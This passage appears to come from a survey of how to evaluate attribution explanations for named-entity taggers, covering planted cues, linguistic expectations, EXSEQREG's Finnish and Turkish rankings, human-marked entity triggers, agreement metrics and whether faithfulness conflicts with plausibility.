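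Sports scores in the CoNLL dataset already work somewhat like a planted cue, and a tagger trained on that dataset can be tested on them without retraining. An evaluator could collect country names that the tagger marks as organisations in score lines and as locations in ordinary sentences. Because the name is the same in both, the change of type must come from the context. An attribution that explains why the tagger chose ORG over LOC for "France" in "France 0 Italy 1" should therefore give substantial credit to the rest of the line. Replacing the digits with ordinary words would show whether the tagger responds to them rather than to the second country name.

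## Inspecting attributions and comparing them with linguistic knowledge

Planting a cue in the training data gives an evaluator a known correct attribution, but only for a model trained on that altered data. For a tagger already in use, the best available reference is often linguistic knowledge. For example, Finnish expresses "in" with a case ending, as in "Kiinassa" ("in China"), so one would expect a Finnish tagger to use the ending when it labels a location. Comparing attributions with such expectations takes little effort, but it is easy to do badly.

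### Reading heat maps without picking the good ones

An expert inspecting a single heat map checks whether the high-scoring words could be evidence for the entity's type and whether any word scores highly for no apparent reason. A map that puts most of its weight on "1917", for example, is worth investigating. But one map can't show whether the tagger regularly relies on such words, and readers can misjudge the colours. Published maps may also be unrepresentative, because even if only one map in ten looks sensible, a test set with 1,000 entities still provides 100 sensible maps to choose from.

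The remedy is to fix the rule for selecting cases before looking at any attribution maps. A workable rule for NER is to draw 20 cases at random from each kind of outcome: correct entities, boundary errors, type errors, missed entities and false alarms. An evaluator who inspects 20 maps has an 88% chance of seeing a fault that affects one map in ten, compared with 41% for five maps.

Type errors are worth splitting by direction, because organisations mistaken for locations and locations mistaken for organisations may have different causes. In a similar analysis for text classification, *Explaining care need assessment surveys* (Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues, 2025) trained models on German applications for long-term care benefits and separately examined cases where the model predicted more need than the assessors had found. The top phrases included "home respirator", but it occurred only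 three times in those cases, so it is only a lead for further investigation.

Researchers should also write down their expectations, in a form specific enough to be proved wrong. An example is "The inessive case will rank in the top ten for locations but not for persons." An expectation like "The top features will make sense for the type" can hardly be proved wrong, because a good linguist who has seen the ranking can connect almost any feature with almost any type.

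### Averaging over a corpus

Averaging scores over a corpus removes the need to select examples, but the evaluator still has to decide how to average. The simplest method in Şerbetci and colleagues' study divides a phrase's total positive score by the number of texts in which its score is positive. This favours phrases that occur only once, because a single large score is not averaged with any others. For LRP, the top phrases occurred twice on average in the corpus. Setting a minimum frequency only moved phrases that occurred exactly that often to the top.

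Their alternative weights a phrase's total score by how far it concentrates on one prediction task:

weight = 1 − (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

where H is the entropy of the phrase's scores across the tasks, and H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any phrase. Applied to entity types, "Mr." would get a weight of 1 if its whole score went to PER, and a word that counted equally towards every type would get 0. With this weighting, the top LRP phrases occurred about 6,000 times on average.

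One of the study's authors then judged the top 20 phrases for each of seven tasks. With the weighted average, the author found 87% of the phrases from integrated gradients and 86% of those from LRP correct. But when Şerbetci and colleagues removed words from 500 test texts in the order of these corpus-wide rankings, the ranking from integrated gradients did about as well as a random one. An expert can therefore judge nearly all the phrases in a list correct even when the list doesn't show what the model responds to.

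One average for the whole corpus can also be too coarse. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) compared a corpus-wide average with separate averages for each dialogue act (the function of an utterance, such as a request). The separate averages did better on a deletion test in every setting. For a tagger trained on CoNLL-2003, the obvious equivalent is to compute separate averages for sports scores and ordinary prose.

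### How EXSEQREG's scores become a ranking

Güngör and colleagues evaluated EXSEQREG by combining inspection with three quantitative checks. EXSEQREG scores each morphological tag by removing it from an entity. The Finnish tagger has 89 morphological tags and the Turkish one has 181.

To rank the tags for a type k, they first compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each tag's scores over the N entities of that type. They then standardise every score e and average the results:

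ê = (e − μ) / σ

average = Σ ê / N

The tag with the highest average gets rank 1. They interpret a high rank as evidence for the type and a low rank as evidence against it.

Taken literally, this calculation can't produce a ranking, because every tag averages zero. If the inessive scores 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 in three locations, for example, the mean is 0.20 and the differences from it are 0.10, 0 and −0.10, which average zero. The published ranks must come from a somewhat different calculation, perhaps one that takes μ and σ from entities of all types.

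Whichever calculation the paper used, a low rank may mean that a tag is common but supports the class only weakly, rather than that it is evidence against the class. A tag scores zero for any entity that lacks it, so rare tags tend to end up in the middle of the ranking. Common tags' scores can move further from zero, and EXSEQREG's regression can turn weak support into a negative score. That may be why the singular, one of the most common tags, ranks last for six of the ten Finnish classes.

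### What looked right and what looked odd

These are some of the Finnish ranks, out of 89:

| Tag | Location | Product | Time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inessive ("in") | 1 | 5 | 4 | 89 |
| Elative ("out of") | 4 | 4 | 67 | 19 |
| Illative ("into") | 5 | 3 | 75 | 87 |
| Adessive ("at", "on") | 7 | 11 | 66 | 30 |
| Genitive ("of") | 2 | 88 | 79 | 7 |
| Essive ("as", also "on" a day) | 13 | 26 | 3 | 2 |
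| Singular | 89 | 89 | 89 | 88 |

Güngör and colleagues point to the location column, where four of Finnish's six local cases rank in the top seven. A random ranking would place at least four of them that high about once in 5,000 tries. They also note that the essive, which Finnish uses in time expressions, ranks third for times.

The product column, which they don't discuss, weakens the first result because three of the same local cases rank third, fourth and fifth there. Perhaps Finnish writers often describe things as happening "in" a program or service, but the idea that local cases indicate places wouldn't lead anyone to expect this ranking. An evaluator who looks only at the location column will conclude that the tagger has learned what these cases mean, but comparing both columns shows that the genitive is what separates locations from products.

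The date column shows why expectations should be set before looking at the results. Güngör and colleagues call the low ranks of the inessive and illative expected, because these cases go with locations. But *A Finnish News Corpus for Named Entity Recognition* (Ruokolainen, Kauppinen and colleagues, 2019), the source of the Finnish data, includes annotation guidelines that list the inessive "lokakuussa" ("in October") as a typical date. Someone who had read the guidelines first might well have predicted a high rank for the inessive. The essive's second place does fit the guidelines, since "vuonna 2016" ("in the year 2016") is in the essive.

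In Turkish, the tag for proper nouns ranks first for all three entity types. Güngör and colleagues conclude that the tagger relies on the morphological analyser to mark proper nouns correctly. This is plausible, but a proper-noun tag should mainly help to tell names from other words, whereas the Turkish target score only divides probability among persons, organisations and locations.

The third-person possessive, such as the "-u" at the end of "Ali Sami Yen Stadyumu", is common in the names of organisations and places but never attaches to the name of a person. It ranks fourth for organisations, second for locations and 169th for persons. This is more convincing evidence than a tag that ranks first for every entity type, because the pattern could easily have failed to appear.

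But the Turkish locative, the case for being in or at a place, ranks 177th of 181 for locations. If the written expectation had been "locative cases rank high for locations", the Finnish result would have met it, but the Turkish result would not. The paper discusses only the Finnish result.

Güngör and colleagues do discuss one oddity, the high rank of a rare Turkish tag called "Almost". It ranks sixth for organisations and fourth for locations, although it hardly ever belongs to the correct analysis of a word. They attribute this to how the tagger works: it receives every possible analysis of each word and chooses the one that best fits the context. Suppose that the correct analysis scores 2.0 and a wrong one containing "Almost" scores 1.0. If removing "Almost" raises the wrong analysis to 2.4, the tagger switches to it, and the probability of the right entity type falls. "Almost" then gets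 a high attribution score because its presence kept the tagger from choosing the wrong analysis.

They report no test of this explanation, though it would be easy to test. An evaluator could remove "Almost" while forcing the tagger to keep its original analysis. If the explanation is right, the fall in probability should largely disappear.

The same mechanism might explain a stranger result in the Finnish ranking. Five of the top ten tags for organisations are verb features (active voice, finite form, indicative mood, first person and present tense), even though company names are not verbs. EXSEQREG takes its tags from all the possible analyses of a word, so a name that looks like a verb form also gets verb tags.

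### Comparison with a rule-based tagger

Güngör and colleagues used FINER, a Finnish tagger whose rules linguists wrote by hand, to make the comparison with linguistic knowledge less subjective. One of its rules matches words such as "Kiinassa" that are singular, are in the inessive, illative or elative case, and have a label for geographical names. Other rules refer to this one, and further rules refer to those, up to a top rule for each entity type.

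They represented the rules as a graph, with a link from each rule to every rule or tag it mentions. They counted a morphological tag as relevant to an entity type if they could reach it from that type in at most four steps. They then checked whether the tags EXSEQREG marked as important were relevant, using 19 tags and the five most common entity types. The last column below gives the expected precision of picking the same number of tags at random.

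| Type | Tags picked | Relevant picks | Relevant tags among the 19 | Precision | Recall | Precision at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 7 | 7 | 12 | 100% | 58.3% | 63% |
| Organisation | 5 | 4 | 10 | 80% | 40.0% | 53% |
| Person | 7 | 4 | 8 | 57.1% | 50.0% | 42% |
| Product | 6 | 2 | 8 | 33.3% | 25.0% | 42% |
| Time | 8 | 1 | 3 | 12.5% | 33.3% | 16% |

The paper's overall figures are 45.0% for precision, 41.9% for recall and 43.4% for F1, but these five rows give 54.5%, 43.9% and 48.6%. The counts behind the published totals add up to 114, or six times 19, so the totals probably include a sixth type that the paper's table leaves out.

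Random picks would have a precision of about 42% over the five types, so EXSEQREG's 54.5% is a modest improvement. Location is the only clear success, although more than half of the 19 tags were relevant for that type. Seven random picks would all be relevant about 1.6% of the time. For products and times, EXSEQREG did slightly worse than chance.

Some of the errors come from the reference. Two of the three wrong picks for persons are tags that FINER's rules never mention, so any attribution method that picked them would be marked wrong. Güngör and colleagues blame the low recall on very common tags, such as the genitive and the plural, which are reachable from every type because basic rules mention them. Time isn't one of the six entity types in the corpus that Ruokolainen and colleagues describe, so what the tagger labels as a time may also differ from what FINER does.

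A link in the graph also gives little information about how a rule uses a tag. One location rule matches a place name in the genitive if the next word is a place name in a local case, as in "Ranskan Pariisissa" ("in Paris, France"). Here the local case is on the neighbouring word, but EXSEQREG removes tags only inside the entity it is explaining.

Güngör and colleagues suggest treating FINER's output as gold labels. *Multilingual is not enough* (2019) reports an F1 of 86.8 for FINER on the Finnish corpus, which is good but well short of a gold standard. Even perfect output wouldn't be enough to judge another tagger's attributions, because two taggers can agree on every entity and use different evidence. *Old Content and Modern Tools* (2016) explains that FINER also relies on lists of known names, patterns in the structure of names and rules about context. A neural tagger that had memorised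 every Finnish town could recognise them without using the inessive, and this check would mark its faithful attributions as wrong.

### Overlap with the most informative tags

The next check uses the corpus instead of rules. Mutual information measures how much knowing whether an entity has tag m reduces uncertainty about whether it belongs to type k:

MI = Σ p(k, m) log [ p(k, m) / (p(k) p(m)) ]

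where the sum covers the four combinations of having or lacking the tag and belonging or not belonging to the type. Güngör and colleagues took the ten tags with the highest mutual information for each type and counted how many were also among EXSEQREG's top ten. The overlap was 0.3 to 0.7 in Finnish and 0.4 to 0.6 in Turkish.

Two lists of ten tags drawn at random from 89 would share 10 × 10/89 = 1.1 tags on average, an overlap of 0.11. For the 181 Turkish tags, the expected overlap is 0.06. Compared with these values, the agreement is far better than chance.

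However, the published matches include tags from the bottom of the ranking instead of the top. The six matches for Finnish locations include the nominative, which ranks 88th, and two tags ranked 86th and 87th. Only the other three are in the top ten. Each Finnish class has between zero and three listed matches in the top ten. In Turkish, none of the four matches for persons is in the top 20. If the comparison used the top ten and the bottom ten together, the overlap expected by chance doubles to 0.22 in Finnish and 0.11 in Turkish. The Finnish average of 0.49 is still higher than chance, but by much less.

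Including both ends is defensible, because mutual information doesn't distinguish evidence for an entity type from evidence against it. Suppose half of 100 entities are locations, and 40 locations and 10 other entities are in the inessive. The mutual information is 0.28 bits. It is still 0.28 bits if 10 locations and 40 other entities are in the inessive, although the inessive is now evidence against a location. A match therefore shows that EXSEQREG found a tag that matters in the data, but not whether it gave the tag the right sign.

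This calculation doesn't use the tagger, so the ten most informative tags would be the same whether the tagger relied on morphology or ignored it. A high overlap is encouraging if one already believes that the tagger learned the strongest patterns in its training data, but that belief is part of what the attributions were supposed to test.

### Removing a tag and retraining

In their last check, Güngör and colleagues predicted that removing a highly ranked tag would reduce a tagger's performance more than removing an unimportant one. They chose the two top-ranked tags for Finnish locations, the inessive and the genitive, and eight others at random from outside the top and bottom ten. For each of the ten, they deleted that tag from the whole dataset and trained a new tagger twice.

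The table compares the two top tags with the eight others. A positive number means that removing the top tag reduced performance more, as predicted. The ranges cover the eight comparisons, and all figures are in percentage points and apply to locations.

| Tag removed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inessive | 0.31 (−1.83 to 2.86) | −2.73 (−5.44 to −0.39) | −1.31 (−3.07 to −0.21) |
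| Genitive | −2.34 (−4.48 to 0.21) | 0.14 (−2.57 to 2.48) | −1.07 (−2.83 to 0.03) |

The prediction failed. The tagger without the inessive had a higher F1 than all eight taggers that had lost a supposedly unimportant tag.

Güngör and colleagues report this and suggest that other tags could compensate for the loss of the top tags, which are common and occur with many others. The unimportant tags are rarer and occur with fewer others, so the tagger can't make up for losing them.

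Compensation could well explain why losing the inessive did so little harm. The tagger also still had the words as input, including the "-ssa" in "Kiinassa". It is harder to explain why losing a rare tag would do more harm, since most sentences never contained it. The corpus's in-domain test set has 511 locations, according to Ruokolainen and colleagues. If the experiment used that set, a recall difference of 2.73 points is about 14 locations. Removing a tag found on ten of the 511 could directly lower recall by at most 2.0 points, even if the tagger then missed all ten.

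Random variation between training runs is a simpler explanation. Each range in the table comes from subtracting the same tagger's score from eight others, so its width shows how much those eight differed. They differed by up to 2.9 points in F1 and 5.1 in recall, although each had lost only one minor tag. Average differences of 1.1 and 1.3 in F1 mean very little against that spread. The experiment also lacked a tagger trained on the unmodified data, so it can't show whether removing any of the tags did harm.

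A better version would train several unmodified taggers to measure the random variation, and compare the top tags with unimportant ones of similar frequency. Even then, retraining would show whether a model can do without the inessive, while an attribution estimates how much the original tagger relied on it. The original may have relied on it heavily even if a retrained tagger learns to do just as well from the spelling.

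### From a suspicious cue to a test

FINER's rules describe how linguists would recognise a name, mutual information describes the corpus, and retraining produces another model, so none of them shows what the original tagger used. To find that out, an evaluator has to change the tagger's input and observe how its output changes. Removing single tags again would be circular because EXSEQREG's scores come from doing that, so the evaluator needs to test a prediction that the scores don't already contain.

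In the Finnish ranking, the inessive is first for locations and the nominative is 88th. One test is to replace the inessive tag on "Kiinassa" with a nominative one while leaving the spelling alone, which should lower the probability of a location. Another test is to remove the top ten tags together from new sentences and compare the effect with that of removing ten other tags of similar frequency. This applies Şerbetci and colleagues' corpus-wide deletion test to entities, and it needs no retraining.

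Inspection is most useful for deciding which tests to run. The ranking suggests that the tagger might recognise companies by first-person verb endings, which an evaluator would be unlikely to consider otherwise. To test this, an evaluator could delete the verb analyses of company names and see whether the probability of ORG falls. If it does, the tagger is using the morphological analyser's wrong guesses as evidence, and correcting those guesses could make the tagger worse.

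## Agreement with evidence marked by people

A linguistic expectation such as "local cases go with places" covers a whole entity type. People can also mark the evidence for each individual entity, and an evaluator can then compare an attribution with those marks word by word. Researchers have collected such marks for text classification for years, and one project has collected them for NER on a large scale.

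### Collecting entity triggers

In *TriggerNER*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) define an entity trigger as a group of words that helps explain how people recognise an entity. In a sentence about a fantastic lunch at a restaurant called Rumble Fish, "had … lunch at" is one trigger and "where the food" is another. "Fantastic" isn't part of either, because readers don't need it to recognise the name as a restaurant's.

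They collected triggers in four steps:

1. They sampled a fifth of the training data from CoNLL-2003 and from BC5CDR, a biomedical dataset in which the entities are chemicals and diseases.
2. They replaced each entity with its type, so that a worker would see "PER abdicated the throne in 1917".
3. Three crowd workers marked the words that would help to detect the entity or decide its type.
4. They kept the intersection of the three workers' marks.

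| Dataset | Entities | Triggers | Triggers per entity | Words per trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 5,134 | 10,938 | 2.13 | 1.43 |
| BC5CDR | 1,991 | 3,770 | 1.89 | 2.00 |

Hiding the name keeps the workers' attention on the context, which suits training a tagger to handle unfamiliar names. But it also means that the name itself can never be a trigger, even when a word like "Nicholas" strongly suggests a person. A faithful attribution for a tagger that has memorised first names will therefore put nearly all its weight on words that the reference excludes.

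By definition, a trigger should be enough for a person to recognise the entity even if a random word replaces the name. The workers didn't test this, because they were shown the type and looked for words that fitted it, and some words look like good evidence only in hindsight. When Agarwal and colleagues hid both the name and the type, people often guessed wrong. The definition also requires a trigger to be necessary, but when an entity has two triggers that are each enough alone, neither is necessary.

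The intersection of the workers' marks is a strict reference because it keeps only the words that every worker marked. Suppose one worker marks "abdicated" and "throne", another marks "abdicated the throne", and a third marks only "abdicated". The intersection is "abdicated". A majority vote adds "throne", and the union adds "the" as well. An attribution that gives weight to "throne" would score higher for it under a majority vote and lower under the intersection.

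Some entities may be missing from the trigger data entirely. Based on Lee and colleagues' entity counts for the full training set, the trigger data includes 24% of the persons and 25% of the locations in CoNLL-2003, but only 15% of the organisations, perhaps because workers found no triggers to agree on for the many team names in sports scores.

The annotation tool *LEAN-LIFE* (Lee, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) leaves the name visible. The annotator labels the name and then has to select at least one trigger from the nearby text before moving on. Someone who recognised Paris from the word "Paris" alone must still pick a trigger, so the reference can contain evidence that the annotator didn't use.

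### Measuring agreement

Let A be the set of words that the attribution selects and H the set that people marked. Then

precision = |A ∩ H| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ H| / |H|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

intersection over union (IOU) = |A ∩ H| / |A ∪ H|

DeYoung and colleagues count a selected span as a match if its intersection over union (IOU) with any human-marked span is above 0.5, which allows for partial matches. They compute a second F1 from these matches.

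These measures need a set of words, but an attribution is a list of scores. The software package *ferret* takes the K highest-scoring tokens, leaving out any with negative scores, where K is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. For CoNLL-2003, K would be 2.13 × 1.43, or about three words per entity. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not require a choice of K, because it summarizes precision and recall at every score threshold. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at the rank of each marked word.

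In Map A from the first section, "abdicated" has a score of 0.45, "Nicholas" and "Romanov" have 0.20 each, "throne" has 0.15, and the rest have 0. In a hypothetical annotation, people marked "abdicated" and "throne".

| Selection | Precision | Recall | F1 | IOU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1: abdicated | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Top 2: adds Nicholas | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Top 3: adds Romanov | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
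| Top 4: adds throne | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Top 2 of the context words: abdicated, throne | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Map A ranks the marked words first and fourth, so its AUPRC is ½ (1/1 + 2/4) = 0.75. A cutoff of three words, the dataset's average, gives the lowest F1 in the table. Since workers couldn't mark the name, it makes sense to rank only the context words, which raises Map A's AUPRC to 1.

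But the tagger behind Map A had in effect memorised a list of names, and "abdicated" had no influence on its output. Map B was faithful to its tagger, which relied on the year, but the map scores zero because its top two context words are "1917" and "in".

The details of the measures matter more for entities than for film reviews. CoNLL triggers average 1.43 words, so at least 57% of them are single words. If people marked only "abdicated" and the attribution selects "abdicated the", the IOU is exactly 0.5, which fails the threshold. The IOU test therefore requires an exact match for most triggers. Splitting words into pieces can also distort the scores. *ferret* counts every piece of a marked word as marked, so if the tokenizer splits "abdicated" into three pieces and leaves "throne" whole, finding "abdicated" counts three times as much as finding "throne".

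The format of the attribution can also limit agreement. AutoTriggER selects unbroken phrases, so it can't reproduce a human trigger with a gap, such as "had … dinner at". If it selects "a fantastic dinner", the two triggers share one of their five distinct words, and the IOU is 0.2. An evaluator should also report the score of a random ranking. Choosing two of the five context words in the Romanov sentence at random gives an expected F1 of 0.40.

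Both *ferret* and *EvalxNLP* (2025), another benchmarking package, compute token F1 and AUPRC. *ferret* also reports the IOU, whereas *EvalxNLP* counts overlaps above 50% as matches and computes an F1 from them. *EvalxNLP* also measures how concentrated the scores are, which requires no human marks but gives a high score to an explanation that puts all its weight on one wrong word. The human rationales that come with *ferret* are for hate speech and film reviews. Its documentation shows how to explain one word's entity tag, but users have to supply the triggers if they want to score that explanation against them.

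### How far people agree with each other

Human marks are a less reliable reference when annotators disagree. In ERASER, a single annotator's marks had an average F1 of 0.80 against the majority vote for film reviews, but only 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Those figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator's own marks counted towards the majority. An attribution method that scored 0.62 on the Wikipedia questions would be doing about as well as a single annotator. Lin and colleagues report no such figure for entity triggers, so there is no human score to compare an entity attribution with.

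Instructions can considerably change which words people mark. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) paid crowd workers to mark the important words in 100 film-review sentences and 100 commonsense questions, with three workers for each text. They first varied the workers' qualifications. On the commonsense questions, about 17% of the annotations from workers with approval rates above 80% were empty, compared with about 1.7% for approval rates above 95%, although workers were told that empty annotations would be rejected. Some workers at every qualification level marked only the first word or picked words apparently at random.

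Chiang and Lee then selected reliable workers by hand and gave them seven versions of the instructions. One version asked whether removing a word would lower their confidence in the label. On the film reviews, workers who got this version marked 21% of the words, and 10% of the marked words were stop words such as "the". Workers who saw example annotations with long highlighted phrases marked 45% of the words, and 28% of those were stop words. The removal question also produced the best agreement between workers on the film reviews, but adding examples to vague instructions did not improve it.

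The choice of instructions even affected which attribution method looked most plausible. These are some of the agreement scores for the film reviews, as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Method | Removal question | Examples with long phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Gradient | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.27 |

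Integrated gradients agreed with the workers' markings better than the plain gradient did for the removal question, but worse for the long phrases. Each method's attribution scores were the same in both columns, so only the human reference had changed. Chiang and Lee scored each text by its best match among the three workers, which makes all these figures look better. Lin and colleagues asked their workers which words would be helpful, which is one of the vaguer kinds of question.

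Even careful annotators can disagree. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied hate speech, where reasonable people differ about which words are offensive. Agreement on the marked words, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.49 in an English dataset and 0.62 in a Portuguese one. They argue for keeping the share of annotators who marked each word instead of reducing the marks to a single correct set.

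Their results also show that two standard measures of plausibility can rank the same models in opposite orders. Using the English data, they trained one model to match the majority's marks and another to match the union. The majority model had an IOU-based F1 of 0.14 and an AUPRC of 0.75, while the union model had 0.50 and 0.24, so either model could look clearly better if only one measure were reported.

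### Human and automatic triggers as training data

Lin and colleagues collected triggers to train taggers, and the triggers worked for that purpose. A BiLSTM tagger trained with triggers on 20% of CoNLL-2003 reached an F1 of 86.0, about the same as an ordinary BiLSTM-CRF trained without them on 70% of the data. They estimate that marking both triggers and entities takes 1.5 times as long as marking entities alone. In the time needed to mark both in that 20%, annotators could have marked entities alone in 30% of the data, and training on that 30% gave an F1 of 83.2.

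In *AutoTriggER*, Lee and colleagues compared these human triggers with automatic ones, which their method finds by hiding phrases and measuring the effect on a classifier. They trained the same kinds of tagger on each set. The F1 scores on BC5CDR were:

| Tagger and triggers | 5% of training data | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, human | 26.96 | 46.24 | 51.29 | 56.28 |
| BiLSTM, automatic | 24.70 | 43.54 | 50.44 | 54.91 |
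| BERT, human | 66.20 | 71.25 | 73.88 | 75.97 |
| BERT, automatic | 66.50 | 71.84 | 74.11 | 76.58 |
| RoBERTa, human | 75.79 | 80.92 | 83.54 | 83.88 |
| RoBERTa, automatic | 76.92 | 81.63 | 83.87 | 84.17 |

Automatic triggers did slightly better than human triggers with BERT and RoBERTa, but worse with the BiLSTM. On CoNLL-2003, however, automatic triggers did better with the BiLSTM too, by 4.7 points at 10% of the data. Lee and colleagues suggest that human triggers may have less effect because "they do not mimic what the model thinks".

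The numbers only weakly support that explanation. In the paper's main results, the BERT and RoBERTa taggers with automatic triggers score 77.37 and 84.45 on 20% of BC5CDR, compared with 76.58 and 84.17 here. Those discrepancies are about as large as the differences between human and automatic triggers. A BiLSTM tagger of the same design shows a much larger gap, scoring 74.70 in the main results and 54.91 here, so something else about the set-up must have differed.

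The automatic triggers also seem to have benefited from extra labeled data. They came from a classifier trained on the full 20% of the data, even when the new tagger was trained on only 5%, so they could contain information from labels the new tagger never received. This would explain why RoBERTa's gain from automatic triggers shrinks from 1.13 points at 5% to 0.29 at 20%, though BERT's gain shows no such trend.

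A more direct test would hide the human trigger and the automatic trigger separately in the same sentence and compare how far the original tagger's score falls. The test should use fluent replacements or another change that AutoTriggER didn't use, because AutoTriggER selected its triggers by the effect of replacing them with padding. Lee and colleagues didn't run such a test or report how much the two sets of triggers overlap.

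Even a large and clean gain in F1 would not show that the automatic triggers were faithful to the original classifier. A new tagger may benefit most from a phrase that the old one ignored, because it would not have learned that phrase by itself. In their last experiment, Lee and colleagues showed a person five automatic triggers per entity and asked which were relevant. Training on the approved triggers improved F1 further once there were more than 50 training sentences. But the person could judge only whether a phrase looked like good evidence. If the original classifier had relied on an odd phrase, the person would have rejected it, which would have made the triggers more useful but less faithful to the classifier.

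*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) similarly found no apparent relationship in text classification between how sufficient a rationale was, as measured by the deletion tests, and how well models could learn to identify its words. Adding rationale information to the input sometimes improved classification in a new domain, but the results varied by task and model.

Human triggers may not be worth the extra annotation time with stronger models. According to Lee and colleagues, marking triggers and entities takes 1.5 times as long as marking entities alone, and *LEAN-LIFE* reports that labels with explanations take twice as long as labels alone. Lee and colleagues found that a RoBERTa tagger with human triggers may do no better than one trained on more labels when annotation time is equal.

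### From agreement to faithfulness

People who treat agreement as a sign of faithfulness rarely spell out why. The argument would have to go something like this:

1. The words that people marked are the evidence for the entity's type.
2. A tagger that outputs the right type must have used that evidence.
3. The attribution gives its highest scores to the same words.
4. Therefore the attribution shows what the tagger used.

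The first premise is doubtful for entity triggers because the workers weren't allowed to mark the name. Asking people to mark names as well could fix this.

The second premise is the main problem, because a tagger can be right while ignoring the verb, or even by relying on the year, as in Map B. If the premise were true, the attribution would be unnecessary, because we could infer what the tagger used from the human marks and its correct output.

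*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the general objection that the prior knowledge in a human reference is independent of the model. Two taggers could both label the Romanov sentence correctly, one from the name and one from the verb. The reference is the same for both, but a faithful attribution method would have to produce different maps for them, so at least one map would disagree with the reference.

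This is more obvious when the tagger makes an error. If it labels Nicholas Romanov an organisation, the human triggers are still evidence that he is a person. An attribution for ORG that highlighted "abdicated" would agree with the reference, although the verb is evidence against the tagger's output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that we should be able to interpret wrong predictions just as well as correct ones, and that tests of faithfulness therefore should not use gold labels. To score agreement on errors, an evaluator would have to ask people what could have suggested the wrong type.

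The attribution method does not use the human marks, so if its scores match them far more often than chance, something must explain the match. The tagger may use the same evidence as people, or the method may give high scores to rare content words whatever the tagger does, and people tend to mark those words too. One way to tell these explanations apart is to run the method on a tagger with random weights. If agreement stays high, it has little to do with what the tagger learned.

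Researchers use human rationales as the gold standard for explanations, but these rationales can fail the usual tests of faithfulness. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that an explanation resembling them may not score well on sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

### Whether faithfulness and plausibility conflict

Some researchers expect more faithful explanations of complex models to be harder for people to accept. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, tested this with six attribution methods on BERT and RoBERTa. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews, the intent of user requests, and the topic of newsgroup posts. Lu and Ma used GPT-4 in place of a human expert to rank the words by their contribution to the label. They compared GPT-4's rankings with those of one NLP researcher on 74 to 86 texts per model and dataset,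 and found rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.86.

These are the results for BERT on the newsgroup posts:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.887 | −0.057 |
| LIME | 0.688 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4 | 0.585 | 0.307 |
| Attention weights | 0.435 | 0.419 |
| Gradient × input | 0.268 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.613 |
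| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.682 |

GPT-4 had no access to BERT's internals, yet the words it chose scored higher on faithfulness than those chosen by four of the six attribution methods. Presumably BERT classified posts by much the same topic words that a reader would pick out, so choosing sensible words was enough to produce a fairly faithful explanation. Shapley values and LIME may have led partly because the test hides words much as those methods do.

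Lu and Ma conclude that the two properties can be complementary, partly because Shapley values and LIME shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on the sentiment and intent tasks. Chance could account for much of this overlap, because the texts for BERT averaged about 7.4 words, and two random choices of four words from a text of that length overlap by about 54%. Over the full rankings, the attribution methods and GPT-4 correlated only weakly.

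The study shows that faithfulness and plausibility need not conflict. Whether they do depends mainly on the model. An attribution map can be both faithful and plausible if the tagger recognises people by verbs such as "abdicated". If the tagger relies on the year instead, no map can be both, even with a better attribution method.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined several methods for training image models to use human-like evidence, in a controlled setting with a planted shortcut. Training the explanations to align with human evidence improved plausibility more consistently than fidelity, the study's term for faithfulness. Another method, which trained for sufficiency, made models more robust when the shortcut changed but lowered the fidelity of their explanations.

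### When plausibility is worth measuring

Plausibility still matters. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that the ultimate goal of an explanation is to be useful, and that it must be intelligible to be useful and plausible to be intelligible.

But the last step of that argument is too strong for heat maps. Map B is implausible, yet a developer can see that it attributes the label to the year, and can act on that. Plausibility matters more to a reader who needs to follow the case for a label than to one who needs to find a fault in the tagger. For a clinician checking a drug name, a highlighted phrase such as "once daily" is helpful because it is good evidence that the name is a drug. She could use it even if the tagger had not used it, as long as nobody told her it was the tagger's reason.

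Evidence marked by people is also useful for finding taggers that are right for the wrong reasons. A low agreement score identifies the entities whose attributions a developer should read first, but it is ambiguous by itself. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, notes that an explanation that looks unreasonable may be due to the model or to the explanation method.

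Testing the attribution method on planted cues first makes it less likely that the method is at fault when its top words differ from those people marked. The developer can then collect the entities that the tagger labelled correctly but whose top context words nobody marked, and change those words. If replacing "in 1917" with "in silence" makes the tagger stop recognising "Nicholas Romanov", the fault is in the tagger. If the tagger still recognises the name, the attribution was probably wrong, or the name alone was enough.

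## Studies of people judging and using attributions

When an evaluator compares attributions with human-marked evidence, nobody has to read a heat map or act on one. To find out whether heat maps help, an evaluator has to show them to people and measure what those people do. Researchers have measured four things:

| | Typical measurement |
|---|---|
| Liking | Readers rate how helpful, satisfying or trustworthy an explanation is |
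| Reading | Readers say how important a word was, and researchers check what influenced the answer besides the displayed score |
| Predicting | Readers guess the model's output with the help of the explanation (simulatability) |
| Deciding | Readers accept or reject the model's outputs, some of which are wrong |

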